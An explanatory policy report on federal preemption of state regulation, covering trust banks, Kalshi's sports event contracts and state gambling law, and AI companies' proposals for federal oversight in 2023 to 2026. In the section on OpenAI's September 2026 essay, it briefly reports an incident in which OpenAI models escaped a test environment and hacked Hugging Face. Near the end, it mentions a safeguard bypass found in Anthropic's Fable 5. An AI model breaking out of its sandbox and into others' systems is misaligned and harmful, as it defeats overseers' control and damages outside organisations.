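There has been little sign of a gap in which neither state nor federal rules apply. A trust bank must meet the OCC's opening requirements before it can do business. The GENIUS Act's duties and its preemption of state law take effect together, no later than 18 January 2027. Companies that convert keep their state supervisor until the federal one takes over.

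## Prediction markets and state gambling law

Coinbase and Circle had to apply for their federal charters. Kalshi, which runs an exchange where people trade on future events, already had federal status when states ordered it to stop offering sports contracts in 2025. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures and similar markets, had registered it in 2020. Kalshi replied that state gambling laws did not apply to a federally registered exchange.

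### Event contracts and self-certification

An event contract typically pays $1 if something happens and nothing if it doesn't. Kalshi's *Complaint* (2023), filed in an earlier lawsuit against the CFTC, explains that traders set the price, between 1 and 99 cents. If a "yes" on a government shutdown costs 60 cents, the matching "no" costs 40, and traders think a shutdown is about 60 percent likely. These contracts can work like insurance. A hotel chain on the Gulf Coast could buy "yes" on a major hurricane to offset lost bookings, and a storm repair firm could buy "no" to offset lost work.

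An exchange that offers event contracts to the public must first get the CFTC to designate it as a contract market. The agency took nine months to review Kalshi, according to Judge Porter's opinion in *KalshiEX LLC v. Flaherty* (2026). A designated exchange must keep records, report to the CFTC, monitor trading, manage conflicts of interest and discipline traders who break its rules.

An exchange holds something close to a licence, but it can self-certify its contracts, so new contracts get much less scrutiny than new exchanges. The exchange states in writing that a contract complies with federal law and can open trading the next business day. The CFTC may review the contract, but if it does nothing, trading continues.

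In 1947, at the time of *Rice v. Board of Trade*, an exchange's status as a contract market did not by itself displace state law. In 1974 Congress created the CFTC and gave it "exclusive jurisdiction" over futures trading on these exchanges. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 extended that jurisdiction to swaps, a broad class of contracts whose payments depend on a price, a rate or an event.

Dodd-Frank also let the CFTC ban event contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, "gaming" or illegal activity if it found them contrary to the public interest. The CFTC then adopted Rule 40.11, under which an exchange "shall not list" contracts involving any of these.

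### How Kalshi's position changed

In 2023 the CFTC barred Kalshi from listing contracts on which party would control Congress, partly because it considered them gaming. Kalshi sued, arguing that buying such a contract was "nothing like betting on a game of chance or even the Super Bowl". Its *Reply in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) included the heading "'Gaming' Requires a Game". Kalshi's lawyers told appeals judges that "[a] football game is a game", according to Brownstein's *Kalshi v. CFTC Challenges Contracts on Political Events*. In its appeal brief, Kalshi called a contract on a sporting event the classic example of gaming and wrote that "Congress did not want sports betting to be conducted on derivatives markets".

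Kalshi won that case in the district court in September 2024. A rival exchange began offering sports contracts that December, and Kalshi followed in January 2025. Its customers could soon trade on who would win a game, by how many points, and whether a particular player would score. They could also combine several predictions for a larger payout, as in a sportsbook's parlay. Kalshi advertised "legal sports betting in all 50 states". Sports accounted for more than 90 percent of its trades in 2025 and 95 percent of its revenue, according to Judge Ryan Nelson's opinion in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026).

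Nevada and New Jersey ordered Kalshi to stop in March 2025, and it sued both states. It also sued Maryland, whose regulators objected that it had no state sports wagering licence. In its October 2025 brief in the Maryland appeal, Kalshi noted that the CFTC had declined to review its sports contracts. Kalshi concluded that "upon self-certification, these contracts were approved under federal law".

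Kalshi's earlier and later positions are partly consistent. It had claimed since 2023 that federal law preempts state gambling law on CFTC exchanges. A company can also say, without contradicting itself, that sports contracts are gaming and that the CFTC may ban them but hasn't. But in the Nevada appeal, Kalshi argued that its sports contracts did not involve gaming at all, which contradicts what it had told the judges in 2024.

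### The argument, premise by premise

Kalshi must first show that a sports contract is a swap. The statutory definition covers contracts whose payout depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Kalshi points out that the result of a game affects sponsors, broadcasters and local businesses. The states answer that nearly everything has some economic effect, so on this reading every bet would be a swap. Because the public may trade swaps only on registered exchanges, ordinary bets at a Las Vegas casino would be illegal.

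Porter thought the CFTC could exclude far-fetched cases by rule. Nelson replied that this concedes that Congress's definition includes them. The states have the stronger argument here, because it is hard to believe that Congress outlawed casino sportsbooks in a financial reform law without anyone noticing. But the statute's wording plausibly supports Kalshi's reading. Even Judge Roth, who dissented in the New Jersey case, wrote that a plain reading suggests Kalshi's contracts "fit comfortably within the statutory definition".

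Kalshi next argues that the CFTC's "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps on a registered exchange excludes state regulation. The states say that Congress used the phrase to separate the CFTC's work from that of other federal agencies, and that two savings clauses preserve state authority. Nelson agreed with Kalshi on this point. One of the savings clauses begins "except as hereinabove provided", which would be pointless if the grant of jurisdiction before it displaced no state law. The Sixth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026), holding that state gambling laws would survive even if sports contracts were swaps.

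Kalshi also needs its contracts to be lawful under federal law, and Rule 40.11, which says exchanges "shall not list" gaming contracts, is a serious obstacle. Kalshi and the CFTC read the rule together with the 2010 statute, which says the agency "may" ban such contracts, and argue that the contracts are allowed until it does. Kalshi's lawyer told judges in May 2026 that Congress meant self-certification to be passive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi's Contracts, CFTC Action Draw Scrutiny in Maryland Appeal* (2026). The states answer that "shall not list" is a ban, and that an agency cannot displace state law by failing to enforce its own rule.

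Nelson argued that if an exchange certified a life insurance policy as a swap and the CFTC did nothing, nobody would conclude that the states had lost their power over life insurance. Judge Kenneth Lee, who joined the ruling, was less sure about gaming because the statute seems to leave the decision to the CFTC. He saw no need to resolve the question while Rule 40.11 remained in force.

Finally, Kalshi argues that it can't obey both federal and state rules. CFTC rules require exchanges to give traders "impartial access", so Kalshi says it can't exclude people in Nevada. Nelson found no evidence that the CFTC would punish Kalshi for excluding them, and noted that Nevada's licensed operators already use location checks. Roth pointed to Sporttrade, which New Jersey's lawyer said offers event contracts in that state while complying with both sets of rules.

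An exchange works better with many buyers and sellers, but New Jersey requires the betting it regulates to take place entirely within the state. A separate New Jersey market would have fewer traders and probably worse prices. That is a good reason for Congress to consider a national rule, but it doesn't make it impossible to obey both federal and state law.

### The rulings

| Court | Date | State | Result | Main reason |
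|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit | 6 April 2026 | New Jersey | Kalshi won 2–1 | The contracts are swaps, and federal law governs trading on registered exchanges |
| Ninth Circuit | 28 August 2026 | Nevada | Kalshi lost 3–0 | The contracts are probably not swaps, and Rule 40.11 bans them |
| Sixth Circuit | 25 September 2026 | Ohio and Tennessee | Kalshi lost | Kalshi did not show they are swaps, and state law would apply even if they were |
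| Fourth Circuit | 18 November 2026 | Maryland | Kalshi lost, with the judges divided | Upheld a lower court's refusal to block the state |

All four decisions concern temporary protection from state enforcement while the lawsuits continue, so none is final. The Third Circuit's test was also fairly easy to meet, because Kalshi needed only a "reasonable chance" of winning, which in that court can be less than even.

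In Nevada, a federal judge blocked the state's order in April 2025 but lifted the block later that year after rejecting a similar claim by Crypto.com. O'Boyle (2026) reported that a Nevada state court extended a ban on Kalshi's sports contracts days before the company won in New Jersey. The Ninth Circuit later refused to pause enforcement suits by Nevada and Washington in state court. According to Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Fail to Pause Nevada and Washington Suits*, the judges reasoned that preemption is a defence and cannot by itself move a case to federal court.

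### The CFTC takes Kalshi's side

In September 2025 the CFTC cautioned exchanges to prepare in case states stopped their sports contracts. By February 2026 it was backing the exchanges in court. Its chairman, Michael Selig, wrote that the agency would "no longer sit idly by" while states undermined its jurisdiction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi Sued by Nevada After Ninth Circuit Clears the Way*.

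The CFTC asked for public comment on prediction markets in March and later proposed to amend Rule 40.11. According to the law firm Freshfields, the agency says the change would only codify its long practice of reviewing contracts at its discretion. The agency's record partly supports this. In 2012 it issued a specific order barring another exchange's election contracts, and found that they involved gaming and were contrary to the public interest, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Elections Betting Pays Off, For Now*.

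In late October the CFTC sued Utah to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. A day later, Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two founders with felonies (Vladeck, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, 2026). The CFTC has also sued Louisiana and is pressing exchanges to ease geographic restrictions, according to The Defiant's *Kalshi Loses Maryland Sports-Betting Appeal in Split Ruling* (2026). That pressure could help create the conflict that Nelson did not find, much as the OCC's definition of a bank's powers helped the agency override state escrow laws.

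By November the Supreme Court had three petitions before it. According to Garman's *The Preemption Gap In Prediction Market High Court Petitions*, one of them would not let the Court decide whether the words "exclusive jurisdiction" expressly preempt state law. ReadWrite's *Kalshi concedes circuit split but asks Supreme Court to wait* (2026) reported that Kalshi has accepted that the appeals courts disagree but asked the justices to wait for the CFTC's new rule. The company has also cited the CFTC's proposals in asking the full Sixth Circuit to rehear its case, according to Law360's *Kalshi Seeks Full 6th Circ. Review Of Sports Contract Ruling*. Amending Rule 40.11 would remove one of the Ninth Circuit's two reasons for ruling against Kalshi. It would not resolve the other, that a sports bet is not a swap, because courts no longer defer to agencies on what a statute means.

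### What protects the customer

| Protection | State sports-betting licence | CFTC-registered exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | 21 in most states, including Nevada and New Jersey | None set by the CFTC; Kalshi launched its sports contracts with a minimum of 18 |
| Problem gambling | Varies; New Jersey's sportsbooks must turn away people who have put themselves on a state exclusion list | No equivalent duty |
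| Forbidden bets | Varies; New Jersey bans bets on its own college teams and on college games held there | Rule 40.11 bars gaming contracts, but the CFTC does not apply it to sports |
| Integrity | Licensing and oversight of each operator | Market surveillance, conflict-of-interest rules and federal action against manipulation and insider trading |
| State gambling tax | In 2025, from 6.75 percent of revenue in Nevada to 51 percent for online betting in New York | None, if preemption holds |

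Ohio and other states (Ohio Attorney General, 2025) warned that Kalshi's position would leave sports betting "largely unregulated". This is an overstatement, because the CFTC has rules against fraud and manipulation, and it may detect some abuses better than a state can because it sees trades from the whole country. Selig (2026) promised Congress that he would pursue insider trading in these markets. But the CFTC's rules were designed for people trading financial risk, and they do little for a customer who can't stop betting. A state can require an exchange to offer deposit limits or let customers exclude themselves, rather than leaving these protections up to the exchange.

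Kalshi says its customers are better off in one respect because, unlike a sportsbook, it does not set the odds or profit when they lose. This is partly true, since traders deal with one another and can sell before the event is over. However, a Kalshi affiliate also trades on the exchange, and Nevada's lawyers pointed the court to a company web page that had called the affiliate a "significant player" there.

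Many states have a financial interest in the dispute because they use gambling taxes to pay for public programmes. That can't explain Utah's position, because Utah allows no gambling and so has no such tax to protect. Preemption would make sports betting legal there even though the state has chosen to prohibit it.

### Was federal registration a shield?

Kalshi registered more than four years before any state objected to its sports contracts, so it didn't register to defeat those objections. But preemption was probably part of the attraction. Kalshi noted in 2024 that many states ban all wagering on uncertain events, which would seem to include its contracts on hurricanes. A nationwide exchange would have been hard to run without some protection from those laws, whatever contracts it listed.

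Sports betting is different because companies could already offer it legally under state licences in most of the country. Kalshi chose to offer it without those licences. It also refused to exclude customers in states that objected, although it could have done so and kept operating elsewhere. It clearly would not accept CFTC regulation of sports contracts as a minimum that states could exceed. It may have wanted a single national market as well as lighter rules, but such a market could include Utah only if federal law overrode the state's gambling ban.

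On the addition test, Kalshi took on real duties when it registered, but it already had those duties when it entered sports betting, and certifying the new contracts added little to them. The exit test does not apply yet, because Kalshi still has its registration and hopes to keep its protection from state law. If the Supreme Court rules against it, the company will have to decide whether to apply for state licences or give up most of its revenue.

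The sequence test counts most heavily against Kalshi. The company opened trading in sports contracts about fourteen months before the CFTC asked the public how to regulate them. New Jersey has been unable to enforce its betting laws against Kalshi since April 2025, and as of early December 2026 the CFTC had no final rule to replace them.

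## What AI companies have asked Washington for, 2023 to 2026

When states objected to its sports contracts, Kalshi could point to a federal registration. AI companies have nothing similar, because no federal agency licenses or registers AI models. They have instead proposed the federal oversight they want, and some have asked Congress to override state law in return for accepting it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published a long series of proposals, and the terms it proposed changed considerably as states began to regulate AI.

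### OpenAI's changing terms

Several of OpenAI's proposals involve the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025.

| Statement | Duty that companies would accept | Relief from state law | Could the federal evaluator block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate testimony, May 2023 | A federal licence for the most capable models, safety standards and outside audits | None | Yes, by withholding or withdrawing the licence |
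| Letter against California's SB 1047, 2024 | None | Defeat of the bill | No evaluator proposed |
| Submission to the White House, March 2025 | Voluntary testing | Preemption of state rules on frontier model security | No |
| Letter to California's governor, August 2025 | A European code of practice or a federal testing agreement | Either would count as compliance with state law | No |
| Proposal of three routes, January 2026 | Testing by CAISI | On one route, an exemption by executive order | No; CAISI had no such power |
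| Blueprint, June 2026 | Compulsory testing, annual audits and incident reports | Preemption of state laws on the same risks | No |
| "Reverse federalism" essay, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, incident reports and audits under matching state laws | States would leave technical reviews to federal experts | Not specified |
| Call for mandatory rules, September 2026 | Mandatory national rules, and four more California bills in the meantime | None stated, but it refers back to the June blueprint | Not specified |

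The first and boldest proposal came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In May 2023 he proposed to a Senate subcommittee a federal agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. No state was then close to passing a law on frontier models, the most capable general AI models, so Altman was probably not trying to escape one. Licensing might still have helped OpenAI by keeping out newcomers, as Stigler's theory would predict.

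In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans and hire auditors. According to The Verge Today, OpenAI argued in a letter that the bill would hamper the industry's growth and global leadership. Its competitor Anthropic eventually backed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly at the urging of OpenAI's lobbyists, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. OpenAI said it preferred federal rules, but Congress was not close to passing any.

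Six months after Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, OpenAI sent the Trump administration its proposals for a national AI plan, with preemption first on the list. Lehane (2025), writing as the company's vice president for global affairs, complained that states had already introduced 781 AI bills that year. He proposed that AI companies work with a federal office on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" and let it test their models. In return, they would get classified information about threats, easier routes to government contracts, and protection from state rules on frontier model security. His example of such a rule was SB 1047.

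Lehane said in an interview that part of the incentive for volunteering should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff" (Insurance Journal, 2025; Tech.co, *OpenAI Asks Trump for Relief From State AI Regulations*). He added that state oversight would be nowhere near as good as federal oversight.

The argument about federal expertise was reasonable. OpenAI's submission also argued that heavy state rules could help Chinese competitors, because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. But heavy federal rules could have the same effect. Under OpenAI's proposal, a company could have avoided a state's binding rules by volunteering for federal tests that could not stop it from releasing a model.

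In August 2025, while California was considering a successor to SB 1047, OpenAI asked the state for similar relief. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, urged Newsom to treat a company as complying with state law if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the European code, and it already worked with CAISI, so it would have met California's requirements without doing anything new.

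The European half of the request was more reasonable. Lehane wrote that the code contained duties similar to many that California was considering, so recognising it could have spared companies some duplicate work. OpenAI's agreement with CAISI covered only tests of capabilities relevant to national security, which made it a weak substitute for a law that also required public reporting.

In January 2026 OpenAI proposed three routes to national rules. One was an executive order that would exempt CAISI-tested companies from state laws. This was hard to reconcile with OpenAI's March 2025 submission, where it conceded in a footnote that preempting state laws "will require an act of Congress". The National Law Review had already noted this difficulty when AI companies hoped an earlier executive order would displace state laws.

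### The blueprint of June 2026

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asked for much heavier duties. CAISI would have to test the most capable models before their public release, and developers would have to publish its findings and their response. Developers would also have to hire an independent auditor every year, report serious incidents, secure the files that contain an unreleased model, and protect whistleblowers. OpenAI had asked for "liability protections" in March 2025, but in this blueprint it rejected "blanket safe harbors" for companies whose models cause severe harm.

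CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not "approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed a legal deadline for finishing a test, even because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress would preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". States would keep authority over subjects such as youth protection, electricity and AI education.

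The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a line-by-line review of the blueprint two weeks later. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, found that the blueprint specified preemption "far more fully" than the measurement methods, risk thresholds and assessors the rest of the plan depended on. For example, there is no agreed way to measure how close AI is to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. The blueprint makes this a testing priority, but CAISI would develop the measurements later with the companies and others. The blueprint also does not define "severe risk".

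Khan warned that Congress might displace state law before building the federal system, leaving companies with neither for a time. Definitions alone can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later companies still lacked a settled definition of the incidents they had to report.

The blueprint gives preemption only one sentence, and Khan also criticised its wording as inviting years of litigation. So the imbalance comes more from how much work each part needs than from the drafting. Congress can displace a state law by passing a clause, but creating a reliable test for a dangerous model takes more than that.

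OpenAI wrote that preemption should come "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", but didn't specify whether the framework had to be operating or only passed by Congress. Compulsory testing would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. If a bill preempted state law on the day it passed, the gap before testing began could last longer than the gap over 911 calls after the FCC's Vonage order.

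Testing would put some pressure on companies even without a power to block releases. A company that ignored a published warning from CAISI would risk its reputation, and probably a lawsuit if the warning proved right. The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from using frontier models that had not been through a recognised evaluation. But these pressures work only if CAISI finishes its tests on time, and the blueprint would let companies go ahead if it did not.

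### Reverse federalism

While asking Congress for a national law, OpenAI lobbied the states to pass similar ones. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism", in which large states copy one another's laws until they amount to a national standard that Congress can then adopt.

By May 2026 the industry's push for federal preemption was stalling. Lehane told Politico that Democratic states would regulate AI anyway, so the question was what kind of rules they would write. He modeled OpenAI's state strategy on the industry's campaign for near-identical state privacy laws. Privacy advocates had widely regarded those laws as giveaways to the industry, particularly because they did not let people sue over violations. Lehane said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules this time, to reassure a public that was turning against AI.

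Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, said every state should require a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 had established that pattern. He warned other states against "policy creep" and said they should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. That summer, OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* said the company had pressed the administration and Congress to give CAISI a central role in those reviews.

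If reverse federalism works and every large state has nearly the same rules, OpenAI's case for preemption weakens, because companies would no longer face much of a patchwork. Preemption would still protect them from a state that later adopted stricter rules.

The strictness of the state laws therefore matters, and critics think OpenAI kept them mild. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a safety group that OpenAI subpoenaed over its work on SB 53, told Politico that OpenAI had worked to weaken that law and New York's. A spokesperson for Newsom denied that any one company had shaped California's decisions. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that resembled what the industry already did had become law.

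Illinois fits this pattern less well. OpenAI at first supported a bill there that would have shielded AI companies from liability, which disappointed some of its employees. It then withdrew that support and endorsed SB 315, which requires outside audits. Calvin had expected OpenAI to fight for a version without audits and said he was pleasantly surprised.

OpenAI went further in September 2026. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national rules for only the few companies building the most capable models. He also endorsed four bills that California's legislature had just passed. One would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and another would set standards for AI auditors. A third would protect children who use companion chatbots, and the fourth would require companies that synthesise DNA to follow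 federal screening standards.

Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not previously supported some of these bills but had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. Forkast linked the change to an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lehane also wanted a legal duty to warn organisations promptly when an AI model under development breaks into their systems.

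The September essay called for governments to set shared standards for when AI development should slow or stop. It didn't propose giving CAISI the power to enforce them, and it didn't mention preemption. By then, OpenAI was hiring more people to work on state policy, including former Amazon and Meta staff, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026).

### Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta

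Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its framework eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. Anthropic (2026) proposes that governments be able to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, and it offers several options for doing so. An agency could fine a developer, bar it from releasing more models until it corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

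The framework also suggests limiting that power by requiring the agency to go to court for a remedy, or by letting it act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an independent finding of serious risk. Policymakers could start with something lighter. The duties would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

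Anthropic would accept federal preemption of state law only if the federal regime were at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework. Even then, preemption would cover only the specific functions Congress took over, such as testing for catastrophic risks. Obeying the federal rules would not protect a company from lawsuits under state law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that the company had supported state transparency laws but no longer thought transparency was enough. A year earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws and asked for a national transparency standard, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.

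Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. The AI industry would fund it, independent directors and industry representatives would sit on its board, and a government agency would oversee it. Google based the idea partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that polices stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Google argues that a FARO could pay market salaries and so hire experts whom the government can't afford.

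Auditors would at first check only whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. Once the FARO had adopted technical standards, they would also assess the developer's safety measures. A developer could respond to an auditor's findings before the report was final, and the report would go to the FARO in confidence. Confidentiality is sensible for details that would help a hacker, but it also means the public would have to trust the FARO to act on bad results.

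*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) describes Google's plan as certification rather than a discretionary power to block releases. Before releasing a materially new model, developers would attest to the FARO that they had followed their frameworks. Google says the federal government should lead on national security, but it does not explicitly ask for preemption and has supported some state laws on frontier models.

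Pielemeier and colleagues relied on a 2023 policy paper for Microsoft's position. In it, the company proposed a new federal regulator that would license the most capable models before deployment, as well as the data centres that train them. The regulator could block a release by refusing a licence, so Microsoft's proposal, like Altman's that year, went further than OpenAI's 2026 blueprint.

Meta rejects any review before release. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued that delaying a model "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. Meta would instead have companies give the government partly trained models and lend it technical staff during training. Officials could then see a model earlier than they would in a test just before release. But Pielemeier and colleagues found no mention of outside audits in Zuckerberg's essay.

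### Leading the Future

People in the industry have also funded political campaigns on preemption. The best known group is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna have given it $25 million, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, have given $25 million each. The group has raised $140 million in total, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams.

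In 2025 the super PAC Leading the Future and its sister organisation, Build American AI, ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws. Leading the Future also spent millions opposing Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. It later endorsed the RAISE Act, and Build American AI endorsed Illinois's SB 315 after it had passed. Despite these endorsements, the group had not given up on preemption. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reported in September that super PACs backed by Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz were still spending heavily for a national framework that would override state rules.

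Accounts differ on how far the group represents OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says that the company has given no money to any super PAC, that Brockman donated in a personal capacity, and that it does not direct Leading the Future. The super PAC also denies receiving money from OpenAI. But Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI, told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his organization's four funders and that the "corporate funders all have a say". Lehane advised the super PAC when it was starting up, though OpenAI says he has no role in it now.

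The preemption campaign is therefore decent evidence of what OpenAI's president was willing to fund in 2025, but weaker evidence of the company's policy in late 2026. By then the policy positions of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had diverged. A group backed by the venture firm opposed both the RAISE Act and SB 315, the laws OpenAI wanted Congress to copy.

### Do the companies just want a venue they can shape?

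Stan argues that OpenAI's state campaign, its call for federal rules and its president's donations are consistent because OpenAI cares less about which government regulates it than about writing the rules. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, similarly describes reverse federalism as a backup plan that OpenAI adopted when federal preemption was failing.

OpenAI's record up to early 2026 fits this account well. It opposed a binding state law, then offered voluntary federal tests as a way to avoid such laws. After Congress refused to freeze state regulation, OpenAI turned to shaping state laws. Lehane has described much of this strategy openly.

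The account explains OpenAI's next move less well. OpenAI endorsed the four California bills after the legislature had passed them, when it could no longer change their text. It asked Newsom to sign them when it could have asked for a veto. Its lobbying had contributed to a veto in 2024, and Lehane had told Politico that these decisions end up in governors' offices.

OpenAI's explanation, that more capable models called for stricter rules, fits these events better. But defensive preemption would also lead a company to accept stricter federal rules as the threat from the states grew. OpenAI proposed voluntary tests in March 2025, when no state had a frontier law, and mandatory ones in June 2026, when California and New York had such laws and Illinois was following. Model capabilities and state pressure grew over the same period, so the dates alone can't show which explanation is right.

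A federal bill that imposed strict duties and left states free to add to them would be a better test of the companies' motives. If OpenAI backed such a bill, it would be hard to argue that it mainly wanted to escape state regulation. In September, Lehane wrote that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", even if it was not exactly what the company would have designed.

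### The five tests, company by company

OpenAI's timing was poor for most of the period. Altman asked for federal licensing before state laws were a threat, but the company first asked for preemption after California had nearly passed a law. Its blueprint asks for federal rules that states can't exceed, and the company has not offered to accept the same duties as a minimum that states could add to. Its proposals improved most clearly in the duties they would add, going from voluntary tests in 2025 to compulsory tests and audits in 2026. OpenAI has also kept working with CAISI without getting any protection from state law, so it evidently sees other benefits in federal testing. The blueprint's weakest point is that it doesn't clearly keep state law in force until the federal tests work.

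Anthropic's conduct looks least like defensive preemption. It backed state laws and opposed the freeze on them, and its framework supports preemption only if Congress meets certain conditions. Anthropic does not explicitly promise to support the same federal law as a floor that states could exceed, but its framework does not make preemption a condition of its support.

Anthropic had other reasons to take this position. *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and that the Trump administration had put it on a national security blacklist after a dispute over military uses of its models. A company on bad terms with the federal government has reason to want the states to keep their powers. This can't explain why Anthropic would also give a federal agency the power to stop its releases, although its proposed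 limits on the agency would protect the company from unfair treatment.

Anthropic already publishes a safety policy, so the framework's reporting duties would add less for it than for some of its competitors. It might gain from a law that made competitors such as Meta bear similar costs. The framework's sequence is better than OpenAI's but not perfect. Outside evaluations would begin within six months of enactment, but Congress could preempt state law as soon as it enacted a strong enough regime, before any agency had shown that it could enforce that regime.

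Google published its plan after California and New York had passed their laws, but the timing is weak evidence of a defensive motive because Google had supported some state legislation. The plan doesn't explicitly request preemption, so the price and sequence tests can't be applied. On the addition test, the plan would at first have outsiders check promises that most frontier developers have already made. The larger concern is that the companies a FARO regulates would fund it, as banks fund the OCC. Unlike banks, its members might not be able to switch to another regulator, but there would be only a handful of them, and they would also supply some of its directors.

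Microsoft proposed licensing in 2023, before any state had a frontier law to avoid, and a licence would have imposed a heavy new obligation. It might also have suited Microsoft, which owns many large data centres and could handle the paperwork more easily than a newcomer. That would be the control over entry that Stigler described rather than defensive preemption. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has since criticised the current patchwork as "regulation without transparent or complete rules", but his complaint is too general to show what the company would accept in exchange for a national rule.

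Meta is the hardest to assess with these tests because it has not offered to accept a binding federal review in exchange for anything. It may not want federal status at all. It has tried to influence the states directly. By May 2026, super PACs backed by Meta and Google had spent $10.7 million on ten California legislative races, Politico reported. Meta's offer of early access to models would add a real duty if Congress made it compulsory. But under that offer officials could not hold back a finished model, and Zuckerberg's objection to even a month's delay suggests that Meta would oppose any strict review, state or federal.

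## Government approval of AI models without a licensing law, 2026

While AI companies were publishing plans for federal oversight, the federal government began to control some of their releases without waiting for Congress. In June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to delay the public launch of one of its own. No statute lets an agency approve AI models, so officials used an executive order, export-control law and informal requests.

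### The executive order of 2 June

The Trump administration had promised to keep government out of the AI industry's way. It began to change course after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, in April. In early May the Commerce Department signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Tech Policy Press reported that some officials spoke publicly of an "FDA for AI". President Trump then cancelled a signing ceremony planned for 21 May, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to PBS. He signed an order without a ceremony on 2 June.

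The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* puts the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of deciding which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help officials choose those partners. The NSA's threshold is secret, whereas the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had shared information about models' capabilities with the public, as Gizmodo noted.

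All of this is voluntary. The order says it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and it gives nobody a right to sue. The law and policy site Just Security pointed out that the order cites no statute that would support a compulsory scheme. The White House said on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

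### Fable 5 goes offline for everyone

Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a federal licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards. The order covered foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

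In his letter, Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He mentioned a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, but did not describe a specific threat. The immediate cause seems to have been a warning from another US company that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards.

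Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said the flaws found with the bypass were minor and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the Commerce Department published no evidence, so outsiders could not check either side's account.

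Commerce had used an "is-informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular export now needs a licence. It regularly sends these letters to stop chip sales to certain Chinese customers. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

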